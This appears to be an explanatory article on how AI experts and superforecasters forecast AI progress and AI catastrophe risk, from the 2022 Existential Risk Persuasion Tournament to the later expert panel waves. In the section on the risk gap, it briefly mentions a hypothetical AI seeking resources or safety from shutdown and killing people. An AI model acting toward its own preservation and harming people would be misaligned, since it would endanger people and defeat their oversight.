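# AI experts and superforecasters on the future of AI, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

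## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on threats to humanity, including artificial intelligence (AI), and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The AI experts gave far higher odds of an AI catastrophe than the superforecasters, and months of debate barely narrowed the difference. In June 2025 FRI began questioning both groups again through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that also includes the US public.

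AI experts and superforecasters disagree about both AI progress and AI risk. The progress gap is the difference between their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much effect it will have. The risk gap is the difference between their probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think it unlikely to kill many people, so evidence about one gap does not settle the other.

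### Superforecasters and their record

The name "superforecaster" comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of online volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together for the next year. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, whereas their scores should have fallen back toward the average if they had been picked because of luck.

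Accuracy here means a low Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it fails to happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. (The Good Judgment Project used the original form of the score, which adds the same term for the opposite outcome and so doubles these figures.)

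Whether this skill carries over to AI is disputable. Mellers and colleagues attribute it partly to ability and partly to motivation, task-specific skills and a good working environment. Forecasters can also learn from regular scores, but they get no such feedback on forecasts of human extinction by 2100. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one domain may not transfer to another, but adds that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields. Some direct evidence comes from forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters and machine-learning researchers both guessed too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second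 year the researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the progress gap. It is a weaker reason to distrust them on the risk gap, because an AI catastrophe also depends on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond, and superforecasters' record in geopolitics may be relevant to predicting those responses.

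### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. FRI then placed them in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. Finally, participants forecast individually again. The 59 questions covered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate as well as AI, and each team had to write up the main arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

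FRI could pay for accuracy in the ordinary way on questions that would resolve within a few years, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes too slowly and good proxies for the distant outcomes are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants each gave a probability and also predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers, and they scored better the closer those predictions were.

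Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that careful people who all look for the truth will land near it, so predicting their forecasts well requires thinking well about the question. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to reciprocal scoring or to scoring on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that was scored neither way. But the researchers could check the answers to those questions. On a question about 2100, reciprocal scoring also rewards participants for simply knowing what their colleagues believe, and it doesn't directly reward their own probability estimates.

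FRI also gave prizes for good written rationales. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would move others "in the right direction". FRI wanted to learn whether people who do well on short-run questions give different long-run forecasts, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* begins to score the first answers.

### The risk gap

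The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, and extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. Neither definition covers a future in which most people survive but lose control of their affairs to machines, which some people who worry about AI fear just as much. The group medians come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, and the ratios are calculated from those medians.

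| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

As the horizon lengthens, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts shrinks but the gap in percentage points grows, from about a third of a point for catastrophe by 2030 to nearly ten points by 2100. Whether the groups disagree more about the near or the distant future therefore depends on the measure. The 2030 ratios compare very small numbers, which people are bad at telling apart. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first stage, superforecasters' answers on extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%.

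In their written rationales, the teams argued mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way of killing so many people. Those who gave low probabilities emphasized the logistics. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that an AI seeking resources or safety from shutdown would have little reason to hunt down the last remote villages. Those who gave high probabilities cited engineered pathogens, nuclear war and technologies nobody has thought of yet, and added that one careless developer might be enough. The logistics argument applies more strongly to extinction than to catastrophe, which is consistent with the table, where the ratio is larger for extinction at every date.

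The superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

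One result from reciprocal scoring supports the lower estimates. The fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers were less worried than the rest of their own group. Among AI experts, these top scorers put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the superforecasters' overall median, but there were only five of them. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small circle who talk to one another a lot, which alone could explain why they predicted each other better.

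### The progress gap

FRI needed someone to decide when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, had arrived. It chose Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and asked for the probability that he would affirm AGI's existence by a given year. Both groups thought he probably would by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about how soon. For 2030, the AI experts' median was 9% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The medians were 46% and 20.5% for 2050, and 87% and 74.8% for 2100.

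The 9% deserves little weight because it is the median of five people. Hadshar reports 3% for all the experts who answered, about a dozen people including the AI specialists. Participants also forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation with a judge who is trying to expose it), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic Atari game. Nine AI experts put the date at 2046, and about thirty superforecasters put it at 2060.

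A question about economic growth shows how misleading a handful of responses can be. Participants estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In the tournament, the median was 25% among five AI experts and 2.75% among superforecasters. When FRI asked again in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among superforecasters. FRI didn't pay participants for accuracy or let them discuss their forecasts in the later survey, so it is not strictly the better measurement, but it suggests that the 2022 progress gap was smaller than the headline figures indicate.

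The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts and superforecasters agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, though the AI experts expected certain capabilities somewhat earlier.

The progress gap explains only part of the risk gap. If superforecasters thought AI safe only because they thought it far off, the two groups should give similar odds once both assume that AGI arrives. The same survey tested this with a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. Without any assumption, the AI experts who replied had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2% and the superforecasters at 0.225%, a ratio of about nine. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave 6% and 1%, a ratio of six.

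Even that comparison is shaky, because the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, so their rise from 0.225% to 1% may come as much from the broader wording as from the assumption of AGI.

### Months of argument, little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "few minds were changed during the XPT, even among the most active participants." There were exceptions on individual questions. On one about computing power for AI in 2030, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. On AI risk, the two groups ended about as far apart as they had begun.

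This is odd because, on the textbook view of rational belief, people who share evidence for months and revise their probabilities in proportion to it should move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely where the outcome could not embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This fits their explanation but concerns only one side, and leaves open why the superforecasters kept their views.

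Participants have offered more ordinary explanations for why the disagreement persisted. The experts and superforecasters had been working on the tournament for months by the time they met, and many were tired. They didn't have to post in the later rounds. They debated in written comment threads spread over dozens of questions, although most of the disagreement was about a few of them. One superforecaster recalled that many of the others saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and that he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If that is right, the tournament shows more about how hard it is to argue well in a comment thread than about how hard the disagreement is to resolve. In 2023, FRI ran a smaller, more focused debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters to find out more.

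### Who the experts were

The experts were few and self-selected, which is the obvious objection to these findings. FRI's full report on the tournament lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters (some of FRI's later posts swap the two numbers). Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and 29 or 30 of those answered the questions on AI risk. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Experts also dropped out at a rate of 51%, compared with 19% for superforecasters.

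Self-selection could have inflated the experts' risk estimates, because someone who already believes that AI may end the world has more reason to spend a summer on the subject than a researcher who finds the idea silly. The recruitment call appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, among other places. The effect of the dropouts is harder to judge, since people may have left because they were busy, bored or unconvinced.

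FRI concedes in its report that the people who signed up cannot be taken as representative of experts in their fields, but it defends their quality. Hundreds of people applied, and two independent analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts selected included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial laboratories. This screening helps show that the experts were qualified, but it doesn't address self-selection, because well-published researchers may also have volunteered out of worry. The 12% and the 3% are best read as the views of AI experts who take existential risk seriously enough to spend months on it.

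A second objection is that the experts' 3% may partly reflect FRI's choice to ask for percentages. In a separate survey of the public, the median probability of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with different examples for each format. An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but at the time nobody had tested it on either group.

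The superforecasters were also a particular sample. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that they lacked expertise in AI and answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It contrasts them with Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI and who in 2023 gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. The two results are hard to compare because the definitions differ and ChatGPT came out in between. Still, forecasters with good records did not all give estimates as low as the XPT superforecasters' 1%.

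## How the expert panel works and what its first three waves showed

FRI designed LEAP partly to address the main complaint about the XPT, that its AI experts were few and largely self-selected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and reports its first three waves. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

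### Who is on the panel

FRI looked for experts a government would be likely to consult about AI, and listed candidates from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The computer scientists were highly cited authors and researchers with top-rated papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The economists were prominent in their field or had published on AI and technology. The industry list combined contributors to leading AI models with technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, FRI picked researchers at random from 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes. It also asked invitees to recommend others, including two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

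The resulting panel had 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Self-selection remained a problem. The four lists eventually included about 4,000 people, but only 280 of them (about 7%) completed a survey. Others joined on a recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those FRI first set out to reach but 28% of those who answered, while the share from top AI labs fell from 18% to 8%.

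FRI corrects for this by raking, a method that pollsters use. It gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones, until the panel resembles the original lists in age, gender, education, experience, region, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. Each of the four kinds of expert also counts for a quarter of the total. The correction barely changed the results, with a median effect on forecasts of zero and a maximum of 0.38 standard deviations. That is reassuring about the traits FRI measured, but weighting by them cannot fully correct for experts who joined because of their views on AI.

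The superforecasters came mainly through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of them. Most had earned the label in the IARPA contest, and the rest had earned it by their accuracy on the company's public forecasting site. FRI does not reweight their answers.

### Percentiles and pay

Each survey has five or six questions, with background information and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. When a question asks for a quantity, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone whose 25th percentile is 8% sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be lower than that. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles shows how unsure each person is, which lets FRI separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people. Among the experts, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

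The scoring rule for percentiles penalises misses unevenly. For the 25th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large when a forecast is too high as when it is too low. Suppose a panelist considers raising her answer slightly, and let p be her probability that the outcome will fall below it. Raising it adds 0.75 per point to her penalty with probability p and removes 0.25 per point with probability 1 − p. The two effects balance when 0.75p = 0.25(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting her true 25th percentile. FRI uses the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates, both of which also reward honest answers.

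Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000. Additional prizes depend on accuracy scores. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to make extreme forecasts. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, so differences in effort may explain some of the gap between their answers.

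### What changed from the XPT

In LEAP, everyone forecasts alone. Murphy and colleagues say FRI dropped the XPT's debates because they had generally failed to resolve disagreements. LEAP's expert group is also much broader than the XPT's, and its questions are mostly about progress, such as how well AI will do mathematics, how much electricity it will use, and how many people will turn to it for company. None of the first three waves asked about human extinction. FRI first devoted a survey to major risks from AI in Wave 9, in May and June 2026, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers.

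FRI chose LEAP's experts differently from the XPT's and asked them different questions, so a smaller gap between the groups in LEAP would not mean that anyone had changed their mind. LEAP also cannot show whether argument would bring the groups together. Most importantly, agreement about progress in these waves does not show that the gap on risk has closed.

The broader mix of experts may matter less than expected, at least for forecasts of progress. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), where chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not noticeably more excited. Each group is small, however, so the comparisons could easily have missed moderate differences.

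### Experts against superforecasters

To compare experts with superforecasters, FRI used 14 questions on which it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more AI progress. It counted each date and percentile separately, which gave 68 forecasts. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 47 of them (69%), expected less progress in 18 (26%) and expected more in 3 (4%).

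The 68 forecasts are not independent, because some come from the same question. Superforecasters expected less progress on 18 of them, six of which come from one question about driverless cars. The three on which they expected more progress are the three percentiles of one question about drugs in 2040.

Some of the sharpest disagreement was over the share of US ride-hailing trips that would take place in driverless cars. A car counted as driverless if it needed no human intervention, at least within a limited area or set of conditions. FRI put the share at 0.27% in late 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, below the public's 12%.

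Medians don't show how much two groups overlap, so FRI also reports Cliff's delta. If every expert is paired with every superforecaster, delta is the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which the superforecaster's is higher. It is 0 if the two groups' forecasts have the same distribution and 1 if every expert is above every superforecaster. For driverless trips in 2030, delta was 0.37, which means the expert's forecast is higher in (1 + 0.37) / 2 = 68.5% of pairs and the superforecaster's in 31.5%, counting each tie as half a pair for each group. A quarter of superforecasters gave a median forecast of 25% or more, which is higher than the typical expert's.

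The table shows the median forecasts on driverless trips and AI-discovered drugs, converted in the same way. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups held the same spread of views. FRI counts p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Forecast | Cliff's delta | p-value | Expert higher, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips, 2027 | 0.45 | below 0.001 | 72.5% |
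| Driverless trips, 2030 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 68.5% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 57% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 0.037 | 0.66 | 52% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | −0.23 | below 0.01 | 38.5% |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, explained his driverless-car forecast to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed the share would double every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert's 2027 forecast was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland guessed that fast progress in AI generally had raised experts' expectations for cars, whereas he gave more weight to physical obstacles and city-by-city regulation. He compared AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

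His explanation works better for 2027 than for 2030, because his own 2030 forecast was close to the experts' and twice the superforecasters' median. The two groups also disagreed less about 2030 than it seems, since both expected driverless cars to spread very fast. Going from 0.27% to the experts' 20% in six years takes growth of about 105% a year, and reaching the superforecasters' 8% takes about 76%. Compounding turned this moderate difference in growth rates into a large difference in 2030.

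Drugs were the exception to the general pattern. FRI asked what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI had helped to discover. The median expert forecast 25% for 2040, and the median superforecaster 45%. The groups did not differ significantly for 2027 or 2030. Some experts with low forecasts pointed out that a new drug can take more than ten years to win approval, which limits the share possible by 2030 but matters much less by 2040. Superforecasters may be more cautious about how fast a technology spreads than about how widely it is eventually used. That would fit Mayland's battery, but it can't be a general rule, because superforecasters also expected AI to have less overall impact on society by 2040 than experts did.

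### Why "indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal"

Across all 68 forecasts, delta was 0.098, meaning that a random expert expects more progress than a random superforecaster in about 55% of pairs, ignoring ties. This difference is small, and the survey was poorly suited to detecting small differences. With 60 superforecasters and about 300 experts, delta has to reach roughly 0.16 to be statistically significant, by the usual approximation. The 2027 drug forecast, with a delta of 0.14, was therefore classified as "indistinguishable".

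The overall delta between experts and the public was 0.16, less than twice the delta between experts and superforecasters. Yet experts and the public were indistinguishable in only 9% of forecasts, compared with 69% for experts and superforecasters. Much of that contrast comes from the public sample being larger. With some 1,400 members of the public, a delta of only 0.085, on the 25th percentile for driverless trips in 2027, was significant.

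FRI did not show that the two groups were equal, which would have required deciding how small a difference is too small to matter and showing that the real difference was smaller than that. If the groups had agreed on everything, chance would have produced about three significant differences in 68 tests, but there were 21. The progress gap in these waves was real but modest on most questions, and large on a few. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in Wave 4.

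FRI ran these tests on unweighted answers, so people with ties to effective altruism kept their full 28% share of the expert group. This probably makes little difference, since weighting barely changed the experts' forecasts.

### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

The LEAP question closest to the public debate about AI described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI is at least as good as any freelance programmer, does years of research in months or days, and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

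No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so FRI plans to settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030 which one fits best. In 2025, panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. Two other questions, one about AI's cognitive limitations and one about barriers to its adoption, also depend on the panel's later opinions.

Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the paper, noticed that the experts had forecast shares of votes, which are not probabilities, and the blogger titotal worked out the consequences. A panelist might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should then forecast a vote share of 0.23 × 90%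 + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Her forecast would match her own probability if she expected the panel to be unanimous and right.

It is also unclear which question people answered. The scenarios run to several pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question. titotal suspects that many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report would have been roughly right by accident, but nobody can tell how many panelists did this.

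Within weeks, FRI corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote and that a stubborn panelist's forecast of other experts' answers can be more useful than the panelist's own view. He added that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings. titotal agreed about the findings but replied that someone who trusts the panel and someone who thinks it will vote at random could give the same forecast. A better design would also ask panelists for their own probabilities.

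Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, especially in household robots, and so pushed answers upward. Others thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If readers differ that much over what the scenarios describe, even a well-worded question will produce noisy answers.

The fault hardly affects the overall comparison between experts and superforecasters. The question has one date and no percentiles, so it supplies one of the 68 forecasts, and dropping it would move the 69% by about a percentage point. But the fault does mean that the 23% can't be used as the experts' probability of rapid progress or compared with the XPT's probabilities for AGI. A difference between the groups on this question alone would also be hard to interpret, since it could come from different views of AI, different opinions of the panel, or more careful reading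 by one group.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), FRI later asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public directly for their own probabilities of three scenarios very similar to LEAP's. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In LEAP, the average expert had expected 72% of the panel to choose one of those two scenarios. The samples differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the question's wording.

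## How the two groups' forecasts moved in later waves

LEAP's early waves showed how far apart the two groups' forecasts were in 2025. To find out whether the groups were converging, FRI had to ask the same people the same question again. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a Wave 1 question for the first time. The question was how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

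### The question FRI asked twice

Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and the expected level is the sum of each level times its probability. For example, a panelist who gave Level 7 a 30% chance, Level 8 a 50% chance and Level 9 a 20% chance would have an expected level of 2.1 + 4 + 1.8 = 7.9.

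The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average expected levels of participants who answered in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and the superforecasters ended about where the experts had started. The superforecasters also moved further above the public, from 0.32 to 0.64. In Wave 1, the most common choice among superforecasters for the most likely level was "technology of the decade", at 38%. By Wave 8, it was "technology of the century", at 43%. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

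Both groups almost certainly raised their forecasts, but it is less certain that the gap between them narrowed. FRI's summary has no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. About 26% of participants moved by more than one level, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the changes follow a bell curve. If 60 of the 264 participants were superforecasters, as many as in the panel's first waves, the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.12, and the experts' rise of 0.20 has one of about 0.06. Each rise is therefore more than three times its standard error. The difference between the two rises is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.13, so chance alone would change the gap by at least that much about one time in seven.

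The comparison also leaves out about a third of the 399 experts and superforecasters who started on the panel. Those who stayed may follow AI more closely than those who left, and may have changed their minds more. Averaging the levels assumes that the step from credit cards to electricity is as large as the step from electricity to agriculture.

FRI had also published the Wave 1 forecasts by then, so superforecasters who saw that experts expected more could reasonably have moved toward them. Such convergence would not be independent support for the experts' view. But this can't fully explain the changes, because the experts also raised their forecasts, away from the superforecasters' earlier ones. The simplest explanation is that both groups were reacting to nine months of AI progress.

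### AGI and the pace of progress

Wave 8 also had a question about AGI, on which the two groups nearly agreed. FRI asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional did them in 2025. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

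The median probability was 80% in both groups. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty of the median expert, who gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039 and the same chance that it would happen after 2065. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute words the definition differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work, with no limit on cost. This discrepancy makes the dates harder to interpret, but it matters less for comparing the two groups, since both answered the same question.

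The experts' year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so someone with their median answers would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives superforecasters 40% by 2047. In the XPT, AI experts had given a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050, and superforecasters had given 20.5%. The apparent doubling among superforecasters, with little change among experts, is only weak evidence of how the groups came to agree, because the judge, the definition and the people had all changed, and very few AI experts answered in 2022.

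Superforecasters had rarely expected AI to come sooner than experts did. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published results from a separate survey with FRI on whether AI would speed up AI research (METR, 2025). The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, the computing power that goes into AI adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%.

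Wave 4, in November and December 2025, fitted that pattern, though some of the differences between the groups were small. Experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. Experts gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032, and superforecasters gave the same chance by the end of 2033.

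LEAP asked about its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios again in February 2026. The median expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 15%. These figures aren't comparable with the experts' 23% from 2025, which was an average rather than a median and a forecast of how the panel would vote. The scenarios therefore provide a second comparison of the groups in 2026, but can't be used as a second test of whether their forecasts converged.

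### A check from the economic study

Outside LEAP, FRI ran a study of AI's economic effects from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave the probability that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match for AI in 2030. On average, superforecasters gave the slow-progress scenario 45.0% and the rapid-progress scenario 12.6%, while economists gave them 38.6% and 14.0%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical of rapid progress than any other group, and they were usually the most sceptical group in LEAP's early waves too.

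Forecasts differed far more within each group than between the groups, so you can infer little about how fast someone expects AI to progress from whether they are a superforecaster. Among the people in AI industry and policy, for example, the middle half of answers for slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%.

Karger and colleagues also asked how fast the US economy would grow under each scenario. A person's overall growth forecast should be the average of her forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Two people can therefore disagree about growth because they give the scenarios different probabilities, or because they expect different growth under the same scenario. The researchers split the variance in the forecasts between these two sources and found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects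 from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would come.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, the median superforecaster 4.0%, and the median AI industry or policy expert 5.3%.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, suggests something similar. FRI asked how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, and the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term where clinics are poor and people can't afford care.

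Experts and superforecasters both thought the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and about $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The wave was about AI's benefits, so it is not evidence about the gap between the groups' forecasts of risk.

### Risk in Wave 9

In Wave 8, the two groups gave nearly the same AGI forecasts but differed on how good AI would be for the United States. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

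In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

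The 70% does not show that superforecasters have become the more worried group, because it concerns a much smaller event. Its threshold is 50 deaths, while a catastrophe as the XPT defined it would kill more than 800 million people today, about 16 million times as many. Expecting smaller disasters can even lead someone to think a catastrophe less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that some panelists expected warning events to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

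FRI asked about catastrophe in Wave 9, using the same threshold as in the XPT. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

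FRI's public summary gives no superforecaster figures for any of these questions, so it leaves the risk gap unmeasured.

The experts' figures are also hard to compare with those from 2022, because the XPT asked for the overall probability of catastrophe, while these forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress. Their 10% is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, and their 2% is close to the superforecasters' 2.13%, but neither similarity shows whether experts' views have changed.

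To calculate the overall risk from the risks under slow and rapid progress, you also need the probability of each scenario and the risk under moderate progress. The summary gives neither. For example, an expert might put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and give the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Her overall estimate would be 4% if she thinks moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, but 8% if she thinks it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

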